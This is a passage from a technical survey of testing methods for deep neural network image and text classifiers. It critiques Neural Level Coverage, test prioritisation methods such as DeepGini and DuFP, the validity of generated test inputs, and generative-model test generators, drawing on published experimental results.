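Suppose two inputs give a layer of two neurons the outputs (1, 1) and (3, 3). Both variances and the covariance are 1, so all four entries of the covariance matrix are 1 and NLC is 4/4 = 1. Now add two inputs with outputs (1, 3) and (3, 1). The variances are still 1 but the covariance is 0, so NLC falls to 2/4 = 0.5. The larger suite covers every combination of low and high outputs, but its score is half as high because NLC counts correlation as a form of spread.

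#### The experiments in its favour

To test whether NLC measures diversity, Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary test images with suites made from only 100 images by adding white noise. They reasoned that a good criterion should rank the ordinary images highest. These are the increases over the coverage of the training data for ResNet50:

| | Ordinary test images | Noisy copies, same number | Noisy copies, ten times as many |
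|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% |
| NLC, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| KMNC, ImageNet | 2.2% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| NLC, ImageNet | 6,006 | 11 | 113 |

NLC gave the expected ranking for all three image networks tested and for a network that classifies film reviews. KMNC gave higher scores to noise. NLC therefore has a clear advantage for anyone who wants to know whether a suite contains many different images.

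The evidence that NLC detects errors is weaker. On the same ResNet50, NLC was 1.0 for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, 2.4 for Carlini-Wagner images and 22.9 for PGD images, although both attacks fooled the network more than 98% of the time. A measure of errors should have been about equal for the two attacks. As with the DeepGauge criteria, NLC seems to depend more on the size of the disturbance than on whether the network makes an error.

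Yuan and colleagues checked for this by altering 1,000 test images with the same attacks but keeping only alterations that left the network's answers unchanged. The altered images had an NLC of 0.20 or less, compared with 1.0 for the full test set. But the full set had ten times as many images, so a comparison with the same 1,000 images before alteration would have been fairer.

Their strongest result comes from fuzzing. Starting from 1,000 seeds, they kept a mutant if it raised the criterion's value and passed a validity check like DeepHunter's. On ImageNet, the network misclassified 9,975 of the 10,000 mutants kept under NLC and 6,448 of the 10,000 kept in a random search. The random search was at a disadvantage because it kept its first mutant each time, while the guided searches could try up to fifty and also checked validity. A better baseline is the search for new patterns of the fifty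 most active neurons. Nearly every ImageNet picture has its own pattern, so that search should have accepted almost any valid mutant, and it found 7,190 errors. NLC still found many more errors, and they covered slightly more classes.

### When more tests lower the score

Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, two of the three inventors of surprise adequacy, later examined NLC with Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They argued that a coverage criterion needs three properties that NLC lacks. It should be *monotonic* (adding tests never lowers it) and *order-independent* (the same tests give the same value in any order), and it should have a known maximum so that a developer can tell how much remains to be done.

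Their example uses one neuron, for which NLC is the variance of its output. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the suite still contains the first two tests.

Yuan and colleagues noticed that variance can fall as tests are added, so their tool updates the value only when the variance rises. This makes the final value depend on the order of the tests. In this example, if the tests with outputs of +10 and −10 come first, the value is 100, and the tool ignores the later outputs of +5 and −5. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first, the value is 25, and the other two tests raise it to 62.5.

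To see how much this matters, the critics shuffled each test set twenty times. For each set, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These gaps are far too small to overturn the comparison with noisy copies, where the scores differed by a factor of 14 or more on ImageNet, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two ordinary suites of similar quality.

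The lack of a maximum is harder to fix, though Yuan and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in their paper. They did not try to define a maximum because nobody can currently eliminate a network's errors, and they warned that a score of 100% on older criteria is misleading anyway. For example, the CIFAR-10 training images alone can bring ResNet50 to full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, after which neuron coverage can't guide further tests.

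They suggested that developers could stop testing once the variance is stable, because the tests would have explored nearly all behaviours. The critics' example shows why a stable variance is an unreliable signal to stop. After outputs of +10 and −10, any single new output between them would lower the variance, so the tool would ignore it. The variance would be stable after two tests, even though the tests had covered nothing between those outputs.

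#### One layer and one number

NLC adds up the layers without adjusting for the size of their outputs. The critics found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total for every network and data set they tried. Yuan and colleagues seem to have treated the class scores as the last layer, since each of their image classifiers has exactly 990 more neurons for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet than for the ten of CIFAR-10. If so, NLC mostly measures how much the class scores vary. That would explain why it ranks noisy copies of 100 images so low on ImageNet, and it would mean that most of the hidden layers barely affect the result.

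NLC also depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron in a hidden layer, as neuron coverage does at thresholds above 0. In the example with four inputs, multiplying the second neuron's outputs by ten raises its variance from 1 to 100 and NLC from 0.5 to 25.25.

The critics suggested reporting each layer separately, as coverage tools do for the files of an ordinary program. This would prevent one layer from dominating the result, but one suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, so that neither is better overall.

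They also objected to adding up the entries of the matrix, because different patterns of correlation can have the same sum. For example:

| | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each of three neurons | 4 | 4 |
| Covariance of neurons 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of neurons 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of neurons 1 and 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 16 | 16 |
| Determinant | 56 | 48 |

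They proposed the *determinant* instead, which reflects the volume the outputs fill. For two neurons, it is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. The determinant handles the earlier example better. The outputs (1, 1) and (3, 3) lie on a line and have a determinant of 0, and adding (1, 3) and (3, 1) raises it to 1.

The critics acknowledged that the determinant takes longer to compute and does not fix NLC's basic problems. For a single neuron it equals the variance, so it also falls from 100 to 62.5 in their example. The determinant is zero if any neuron's output never changes, or if the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, every suite of up to 1,000 images would therefore score zero.

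### Coverage, diversity and fault detection

The critics also rejected the rankings that Yuan and colleagues had treated as correct in their experiments. Those rankings were based on the assumption that a suite with more diverse images or more errors should have higher coverage, but coverage, diversity and fault detection are different properties. In the original ticket program, an adult's order of sixty tickets exposes the faulty discount while taking only two of the four branches. The two small orders don't expose it, although they take three branches. A diverse suite can also consist entirely of unusual cases and leave ordinary ones untested.

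The critics offered a counterexample on fault detection. They altered CIFAR-10 test images without changing the network's answers. According to the ranking, this should produce a weaker test suite. But the altered images detected 46 of 101 mutants made with DeepCrime, and the ordinary test set detected 44. The critics attribute this to the alterations moving images closer to the decision boundary, where a small change in the network is more likely to change its answer.

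A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better. It suggests they are not much worse, which is enough to cast doubt on the ranking. However, Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 of the 10,000 images. If the critics altered the whole test set, their result is weak evidence about the smaller suite.

Their counterexample on diversity is less convincing. They compared histograms of neuron activations and found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images closely matched the full test set, while copies of 100 images from a single cluster differed from it by almost 200 times as much. So a small sample can reproduce the overall distribution of activations. But 100 photographs repeated a hundred times contain far fewer different cars and animals than 10,000 different photographs, and a tester looking for unusual cars would prefer the larger set.

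The critics recommended that future studies build a series of test suites, each containing the one before, and check how a criterion responds as the suites detect more real or planted faults. Planted faults would improve on counting adversarial examples. But nested suites bring back the effect of suite size that Inozemtseva and Holmes identified in ordinary software, so researchers would also need to compare suites of equal size.

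### Thresholds or a stopping rule

Dividing activations or inputs into cells gives a criterion all three properties that the critics want: a cell stays covered once a test reaches it, the order of the tests doesn't matter, and the number of cells is finite. However, somebody has to choose the cells, and that choice largely determines when coverage reaches 100%. DeepXplore's rule would have ended testing of the digit networks after nine seeds. Such a stopping rule is useful only if there is independent evidence that test suites that satisfy it miss few faults.

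Continuous measures avoid that choice, and they need not all share NLC's faults. The critics mention measures of volume as one possibility. The simplest is a neuron's range, which is its highest output minus its lowest. Outputs of +10 and −10 give a range of 20, and adding outputs of +5 and −5 leaves it at 20, whatever order the tests run in. But the range has no fixed maximum either, and it does not increase when tests produce values in between.

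NLC is easier to defend for purposes that don't require a maximum value. The critics agreed that it can guide an automatic search, and the fuzzing results support this use. It can also help compare two suites of equal size on the same network, provided that the tester calculates the covariance from all the inputs at once instead of ignoring those that lower it. The result then doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, and monotonicity matters less because neither suite is growing.

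## Choosing which inputs to label

A company that runs a network in its product can collect millions of inputs, but somebody has to label each one before a tester can tell whether the network got it right. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. A tester who can get only a thousand inputs labelled would like to start with the ones the network gets wrong. Software engineers call this *test prioritisation*, and had long ordered the tests of ordinary programs by code coverage.

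The usual score for an ordering is the *average percentage of faults detected* (APFD). For networks, every misclassified input counts as a "fault", although it is strictly a failure. If the network misclassifies k of n inputs, and oᵢ is the position of the i-th of these in the ordering, then

APFD = 1 − Σ oᵢ / (kn) + 1 / (2n)

If a network gets two of five pictures wrong, an ordering that puts those two in positions 1 and 2 scores 1 − 3/10 + 1/10 = 0.8, and one that puts them in positions 3 and 5 scores 1 − 8/10 + 1/10 = 0.3. Random orderings average 0.5. With k errors among n inputs, the best possible score is 1 − k/(2n), which is 0.8 here and falls as errors become more common. Feng and colleagues therefore rescaled their scores so that the worst possible ordering gets 0 and the best gets 1.

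### DeepGini

A classifier's probabilities already contain a hint about which answers are wrong. Feng and colleagues ranked inputs by

ξ = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. This is the chance that two classes drawn at random according to those probabilities differ. It is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. A simpler ranking uses *plain confidence*, putting the inputs with the lowest top probability first. The two can disagree when there are three classes:

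| Picture | Probabilities | DeepGini score | 1 − top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

DeepGini puts C first because its probability is spread over three classes, while plain confidence puts B first.

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with two ways of ranking inputs by coverage. The first starts with the inputs that cover the most on their own, and the second repeatedly picks the input that adds the most to what earlier ones have covered. Both methods can produce ties. Under top-k neuron coverage, every image covers exactly k neurons per layer, so the first method gives all images the same score. With neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, 22 of the 10,000 MNIST test images reached all the coverage that the whole set could provide, so the second method had no basis for ranking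 the other 9,978.

On LeNet-5, DeepGini scored 0.984 after rescaling. Surprise coverage scored 0.658, KMNC 0.599, and neuron coverage 0.638 or 0.385, depending on the threshold. DeepGini took half a second, while KMNC took more than nine hours.

Top-k coverage scored only 0.023, which can't be a fair measure of the method. After fewer than a hundred images, none of the rest added coverage, so they were tied. Ordering them randomly would have given a score near 0.5. The program probably left them in a fixed order that happened to put the errors last.

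### A replication with 39 rankings

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared DeepGini with 38 other rankings, of which 24 were based on neuron coverage, ten on surprise and four on uncertainty. They wrote their own code and used four data sets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDb film reviews. Because results vary between training runs, they repeated the comparison with 100 separately trained networks per data set.

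They also replaced the adversarial examples in Feng and colleagues' second test set with inputs corrupted by noise, blur or typing errors. Many attacks stop as soon as a wrong class becomes the most probable, so the right class is often almost as probable. DeepGini detects such near-ties easily. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) had likewise found adversarial data too easy for judging selection methods. When it compared successful adversarial images with intermediate ones that the network still classified correctly, uncertainty measures had trouble telling them apart and seemed to respond more to the noise than to the error.

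The table gives some of Weiss and Tonella's APFD scores in per cent, first for the ordinary test set and then for the set with corrupted inputs added:

| Ranking | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
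| Strong neuron activation coverage | 51.6 / 69.5 | 50.4 / 59.5 | 50.4 / 50.0 | 51.3 / 50.0 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 43.8 / 48.7 | 42.5 / 45.8 | 48.9 / 46.7 | 26.6 / 30.8 |

DeepGini beat the coverage and surprise rankings, as Feng and colleagues had reported, but it was no better than plain confidence. The evidence for the second result comes from the three data sets with ten classes, where DeepGini and confidence could have ordered the inputs differently. Their scores on film reviews had to be identical, because a review is either positive or negative, and with two classes ξ equals 2p(1 − p), which always falls as the top probability p rises.

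Most coverage rankings did about as well as a random order, and some did worse. The test of KMNC was weak, because Weiss and Tonella had to use two slices per neuron instead of a thousand or more to finish in reasonable time. Ranking by surprise scores was clearly better than ranking by neuron coverage in most cases. Chen and colleagues had found a similar advantage for surprise when they compared whole test suites of equal size.

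The 26.6% for neuron coverage on film reviews is too far below 50% to be chance. The reverse ranking would have scored about 73%, almost the same as DeepGini. The network apparently had fewer strongly active neurons on the reviews it got wrong, whereas a coverage ranking assumes it has more.

### Counting causes instead of wrong answers

Many failures can come from a single fault, and APFD rewards a ranking for finding the same fault again and again.

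In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) grouped similar failures and counted each group as one fault. They ran every misclassified image through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and recorded 512 features. They added the correct and predicted classes to these features, compressed the result into fewer dimensions, and used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups. For a LeNet-5 that misclassified 1,215 test digits, this gave 85 groups. They discarded 58 of the misclassified digits that fitted no group.

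To check that the images in a group share a cause, they added 85% of the group's images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. For the ten largest groups of one photograph classifier, accuracy on these held-back images averaged 66.6%, against 27.7% on the other groups. For another classifier, the figures were 69% and 29.8%.

This supports the grouping, but training on some images will usually help with similar ones whether or not they failed for the same reason. The improvement on other groups is also hard to interpret. The original network got all these images wrong, so even a network retrained without extra images would probably get some of them right.

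The same study's aim was to choose inputs without running the tested network. *Geometric diversity* measures how much space a set of images takes up in the VGG-16 features. If V is a matrix with one row of features per image, the score is det(V·Vᵀ). Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. Replacing the second with (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, lowers the score to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and two identical images score 0.

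Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes for six combinations of network and dataset. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30 settings, while no coverage criterion had such a correlation in more than five. The correlations for diversity were modest, at 0.25 to 0.39 for four of the six combinations. The study used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to define faults, which could produce some correlation by itself. As a partial check, the researchers clustered whole test sets and found that image sets reaching more of those clusters did not tend to reveal more faults.

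*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) combines diversity with DeepGini's uncertainty score. The tool starts from 700 random sets of images and recombines them over 300 generations, tending to replace images that the network is sure about and that resemble others in the set. It then picks a set that balances high uncertainty and high diversity.

They scored each set by the number of faults it revealed, divided by the most it could have revealed. For example, 100 images that reveal 34 of LeNet-5's 85 faults score 40%. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

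| Method | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | 47% | 72% |
| Plain confidence | 44% | 70% |
| DeepGini | 42% | 68% |
| Distance-based surprise | 30% | 56% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 14% | 31% |
| Random choice | 12% | 31% |

Diversity thus added two or three percentage points to what plain confidence achieved. Near-duplicates may matter more for some networks. On one digit classifier, DeepGini's first 100 images revealed only 28% of the possible faults, compared with 41% for plain confidence and 42% for DeepGD. The researchers had deliberately undertrained some of the networks to leave room for improvement. Their LeNet-5 got 88% of digits right, compared with the usual 99%, and a better network might have fewer groups of similar errors.

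### Errors made with confidence

A network can give a wrong class a probability of 0.99. Ranking inputs by DeepGini or by plain confidence puts such an input near the end of the list, where a tester with a limited budget will never label it. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that DeepGini misses some errors for this reason. These may be the errors a developer most needs to know about, because a system that refers uncertain inputs to a person won't refer these.

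Confident errors are a particular worry when inputs differ from the training data. In Weiss and Tonella's experiment, adding corrupted images lowered the APFD of plain confidence from 98.2% to 88.1% on digits, but by only two points on photographs. The drop on photographs may not reflect worse ranking, because the networks' accuracy also fell from about 69% to 65%, which by itself lowers the best possible APFD by about two points if the scores are not rescaled. The same effect explains less than three of the ten points lost on digits.

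On corrupted data, ranking inputs by surprise did worse than ranking them by plain confidence on all four data sets, though it came close on clothing (71.5% against 72.3%). Surprise should have done better than confidence if most of the errors were confident ones far from the training data. Confidence therefore becomes less reliable on some altered data but still ranks inputs better than surprise does.

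In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to catch both kinds of error. Their method, DuFP, measures how far an input is from the training examples of each class in the network's last hidden layer. Suppose this layer has two neurons, the classes are equally common, and the network classifies two pictures as cars. The first picture is 0.10 from nearby training cars and 0.11 from nearby training faces. With two neurons, the density of a class falls with the square of the distance, so cars are only about 1.2 times as likely as faces, and the picture is *ambiguous*. The second picture is 0.4 from the cars and 1.2 from the faces. Cars are nine times as likely as faces, but they are sixteen times sparser around this picture than around the first, so it is *atypical*. DuFP combines the scores for ambiguity and atypicality and puts pictures with a high total first.

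Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 other methods on six combinations of network and data, each with clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs. DuFP had the best APFD in 14 of these 18 cases and the second best in the other four. This is good evidence for combining the two scores, though it comes from the method's own developers. A higher overall APFD doesn't show how many of the high-confidence errors moved up the list. DuFP also needs the training data and the network's activations, whereas ranking by confidence alone needs only the network's output.

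### Other goals, and when to stop

Inputs chosen to expose errors give a misleading estimate of how often the network is wrong. If the network misclassifies 60 of the 100 images it is least certain about, its overall accuracy may still be 98%. Testers who want to estimate accuracy need a set that resembles the data as a whole.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 selection methods for finding errors, estimating accuracy and choosing data for retraining. They covered 1,640 scenarios, using 13 networks for images, text and Android apps, and five kinds of changed data. Earlier work was much narrower. Of 26 papers they surveyed, 23 used images, two used text and one used Android apps.

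Methods that favour varied inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues count neuron coverage, KMNC and geometric diversity among these diversity methods, so coverage might be more useful for estimating accuracy than for finding errors. However, the group's result doesn't mean that every method in it did well. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear change in the methods' performance across the different kinds of changed data. The methods that were best at finding errors also tended to be slower, so a tester has to weigh computing time against the cost of labels.

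*AdaStop* (2026) addresses how far down the list to label. If a label costs c and finding a failure is worth v, labelling is worthwhile only while the fraction of inputs that are failures exceeds c/v. For example, with 1-euro labels and failures worth 5 euros, the tester should stop when fewer than one in five labels reveals a failure. The tool estimates this rate from the latest labels. In tests on three image data sets with eight ways of choosing inputs, it found 65% to 84% of the failures while saving 70% to 91% of the labelling budget.

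Such a rule works if errors become steadily rarer down the list, and *AdaStop* confirmed with a statistical test that they did in all its settings. But when the list is sorted by confidence, the failures that remain after stopping are the ones the network was most sure about. If those are more harmful than the rest, a tester who assigns the same value v to every failure will stop too soon. The tester can guard against this by using part of the labelling budget on a random sample of the remaining inputs, which would also show how common confident errors are.

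## Whether the tools found anything beyond adversarial examples

Testers who rank collected inputs know that those inputs belong to the task. Tools such as DLFuzz generate new inputs, and critics suspect that these tools simply perform adversarial attacks. DLFuzz's search would be an adversarial attack if its objective had no term for activating neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared attacks to fuzzing and counted each successful attack as a defect found. Li, Ma and colleagues had already attributed the errors that such tools found to the adversarial search rather than to coverage.

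Critics say that adversarial examples are weak evidence of how a network performs in ordinary use. A gradient search can find an error near almost any image, even when an ordinarily trained network is good at its task. These errors matter if somebody is likely to attack the system. Riccio and Tonella (2022) argue in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that tools that change pixels are more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because cameras rarely produce such changes unless they malfunction.

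To answer the charge that a tool finds only adversarial examples, its developers would have to show that its inputs are valid and that the expected answers are still right. A good adversarial example meets both conditions, so they would also need to show either failures that adversarial attacks don't find, such as ones that persist after adversarial training, or a cause that the network's developers can act on, such as a gap in the training data.

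### Valid inputs and preserved labels

Riccio and Tonella call an input *valid* if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels. The input need not be realistic. A crudely edited photograph of a dog is a valid input for an animal classifier, but a photograph of a car is not. An ordinary program can reject invalid input, as a square-root function rejects a negative number, but an animal classifier given a photograph of a car still outputs an animal label.

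Suppose a tool alters a handwritten 5 until the network classifies it as a 6. If the image still shows a 5, the network is wrong. If it now shows a 6, the image is valid but the original label no longer applies, and the network is right. If it shows a grey smear, no label is correct. A tool that only compares the network's output with the original label counts all three cases as failures.

### Automatic checks

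Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder to check the validity of generated images without asking people. They trained it on the same images as the tested network, then calculated the probability that it would reconstruct each generated image. They called an image invalid if this probability was below a cut-off. For handwritten digits, they chose the cut-off that best separated real digits from small pictures of clothing.

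One study checked whether the tests generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that looks for inputs meeting a coverage requirement, were valid. It used four networks for handwritten digits and four for photographed house numbers. On average, 42% of the tests were invalid. For handwritten digits, more than 90% of DeepXplore's images with a covered rectangle were invalid, compared with less than 1% of those with small black patches. All of DeepConcolic's images were invalid.

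Invalid images also raised coverage. On LeNet-1, a hundred DeepXplore images that passed the validity check covered 69.2% of the neurons, a hundred that failed it covered 67.3%, and the two sets together covered 80.8%. Doubling the number of images could explain part of that rise, but neuron coverage doesn't distinguish valid images from invalid ones.

Across all networks, tools and four coverage criteria, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure is inflated because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests. Without DeepConcolic, the share is about 58%.

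Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search also favoured probable images. The new search produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits as before and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers, from 200 seeds per network. However, they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to check the results. A gradient search that can fool a classifier might also fool the autoencoder.

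Whether an image is rejected also depends on which generative model is used to check it. For one of the handwritten-digit networks, the autoencoder rejected less than 1% of DLFuzz's images, while PixelCNN++, another generative model, rejected all of them.

*Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studied retraining using 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. Retraining did up to 21.5% better when it took the distribution of the errors into account.

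*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (Berend, 2021), a short follow-up, gives more detail. An image counted as *out of distribution* if its score was more unusual than those of 99% of the training images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this check reduced the number of errors found by a search guided by neuron coverage from 24,646 to 10,983. For a search guided by KMNC, the number fell only from 3,656 to 3,299.

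Berend also retrained networks on 10,000 errors and tested them on 2,000 others. Retraining only on errors that passed the check gave 10.05% higher accuracy than retraining on errors chosen at random. Retraining only on rejected errors lowered accuracy by 54.62% on average. So the check separates errors that help retraining from errors that harm it, at least when the networks are tested on other generated errors. These results don't show that people would find the rejected images meaningless.

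*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) cautions that some detectors treat an uncertain answer as a sign that an image is foreign to the task, and others treat unusual internal features that way, though an image can have either and still belong to the task. For example, a network's answer may be uncertain for a blurred photo of a cat, and a filter that discards the photo removes the kind of image a tester wants. The paper finds that outlier exposure, the technique behind Berend's check, does not solve this problem.

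### What people see in the images

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people recruited online to judge images generated by five tools. They ran each tool on images of the digit 5 and of pizzas until it had produced 100 failures for each kind of digit image and 20 for ImageNet photographs. They modified DeepXplore to test one network instead of comparing several, and did not run DeepJanus on the photographs. Two people classified each image or marked it as not belonging to the task, and the researchers excluded images if the two disagreed about validity.

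The first figure in each cell is the percentage of images judged valid, and the second is the percentage of those valid images that kept their label:

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | The input to a generative model | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
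| Feature Perturbations | Activations inside a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Curves that describe the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

Validity alone can be misleading. People accepted 90% of Sinvad's house numbers as valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about 8% of its reported failures were real. DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is surprisingly low for a tool that makes such small changes. The photographs are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so some people may have misread the originals too.

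The human answers also undermine Dola and colleagues' estimate. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, their check rejected 65 of the 75 images that people considered valid and accepted all 18 that people considered invalid. Real MNIST digits have a black background, which DeepXplore often turns grey. People ignore the background, but a grey one is unlike anything in the autoencoder's training data. On ImageNet, the check accepted every image, including Sinvad pictures that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts. These failures are hidden in the average over all tools and tasks, where two automatic checks agreed with people 78% of the time.

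DeepXplore and DLFuzz therefore produce more valid inputs than the automatic check indicated. But DLFuzz's images are so often valid because its changes are tiny, so this result does little to answer the charge that the tools find only adversarial examples. Tools that make larger changes can find failures that adversarial attacks miss, but they are also more likely to change the correct answer for an input.

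### Larger changes from generative models

In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Dunn, Pouget and colleagues tried to make large changes to images without changing their correct labels. Their method, listed as Feature Perturbations in the table above, uses BigGAN, a network that generates a photographic image from random numbers and a class name. BigGAN's early layers control broad features such as an object's shape and position. The method generates an image that the tested network classifies correctly, then follows the gradient to adjust activations in the first six of BigGAN's 18 layers until the tested network confidently gives a chosen wrong answer.

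A picture can change by thousands of pixels and keep the same label, as when a dog moves across a lawn. In 1,000 trials, every altered picture differed from its original by more than the usual limits for adversarial attacks. In earlier experiments, people judged that about 80% of the altered pictures kept their label.

#### Failures that remain after adversarial training

If these failures had the same causes as adversarial examples, adversarial training should help against both. Dunn and colleagues generated tests that fooled EfficientNet-B4, a strong image classifier, and gave them to two adversarially trained networks. The two networks classified 56% and 53% of the pixel attacks correctly, but only 27% and 24% of the pictures altered through BigGAN. On tests that fooled an ordinary ResNet50, they classified 36% and 32% of the pixel attacks correctly, and 25% and 22% of the BigGAN pictures.

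Changed labels explain some of the gap. If a fifth of the altered pictures no longer showed the original class, a network could classify those correctly and still be marked wrong. Leaving them out would raise EfficientNet's accuracy from 27% to at most 34%, still far below 56%, and ResNet50's from 25% to at most 31%, which is close to 36%. The EfficientNet result is therefore much better evidence that the method finds different failures. Testing the two adversarially trained networks on BigGAN's unaltered pictures would be a further check, since they may do poorly on all such pictures.

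#### Faults with a known cause

Dunn and colleagues also planted eight faults by retraining networks on biased photographs. One network learned to call a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one. They generated 200 tests for each network and counted how many showed the planted feature changing in the expected direction:

| Planted rule | From the first class | From the second class |
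|---|---|---|
| Alp if the colours are strong, volcano if they are weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if it is cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if there are none | 69% | 11% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if it is on the left | 15% | 16% |

A developer who sees the sky cloud over in test after test can collect photographs of palaces in bad weather. An imperceptible attack would also make the network call a palace a castle, but it wouldn't show why, so Dunn and colleagues gave earlier methods a score of 0%. A better baseline would be how often the sky clouds over when the network has no planted fault, because real photographs of castles may also have darker skies. The researchers also judged the pictures themselves, knowing which feature to look for.

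When no faults had been planted, the causes of failures were much harder to identify. The method found at least 200 failures in EfficientNet-B4 for each pair of classes, but no simple feature such as the sky explained them. Dunn and colleagues argued that networks mostly rely on features that people have no words for. If so, a tool can find failures that pixel attacks cannot, without showing the developer anything specific to fix.

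#### Diffusion models

Newer image generators might keep labels more reliably. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a *diffusion model*, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early text-to-image system, trained further for each task.

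All three used the same search. It starts from 100 generated images, keeps those the tested network classifies correctly, and changes the numbers the generator used to make them. It favours changes that narrow the gap between the probabilities of the right class and the most likely wrong one. Like the usual adversarial attack, the search looks for the nearest wrong answer, but it doesn't use the network's gradient. Two people judged each failing image, and 364 people took part in total.

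Each cell gives the number of failures, the number that both people considered valid, and the number of those that kept their label, for the larger of two step sizes:

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| House numbers | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
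| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

On pizzas, 86% of the diffusion model's failures were real. On house numbers, only 4 of its 95 were, although the tool reported more failures there than either rival. The model had learned from colour pictures before its extra training, which Maryam and colleagues suggest is why it had trouble producing greyscale digits in the first place. (Their text says that it kept up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on small photographs, but their own counts of 37 and 5 give a factor of about seven.)

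These validity rates look worse than Riccio and Tonella's partly because images the two people disagreed on still count in the total. Even so, a developer can't rely on the number of failures from any of these generators without asking people to look at a sample.

### Maps of where a network fails

Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, tried to describe failures in terms a developer can understand. They looked through handwritten digits and agreed on features to describe them, such as boldness, slant and gaps in the line. They then looked for a formula to measure each feature. For example, the number of bright pixels correlated with people's ratings of boldness at 0.67. They dropped "smoothness" because people disagreed about it and no formula matched their ratings.

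DeepHyperion places digits on a map whose two axes are boldness and lean, each divided into up to 25 steps. It represents each digit as a set of curves. To fill the map, it repeatedly picks a digit from it, bends the curves slightly and finds the cell where the new digit belongs. It keeps the new digit if that cell is empty or if the digit is closer to being misclassified than the one already there. The finished map shows what kinds of digit the network gets wrong.

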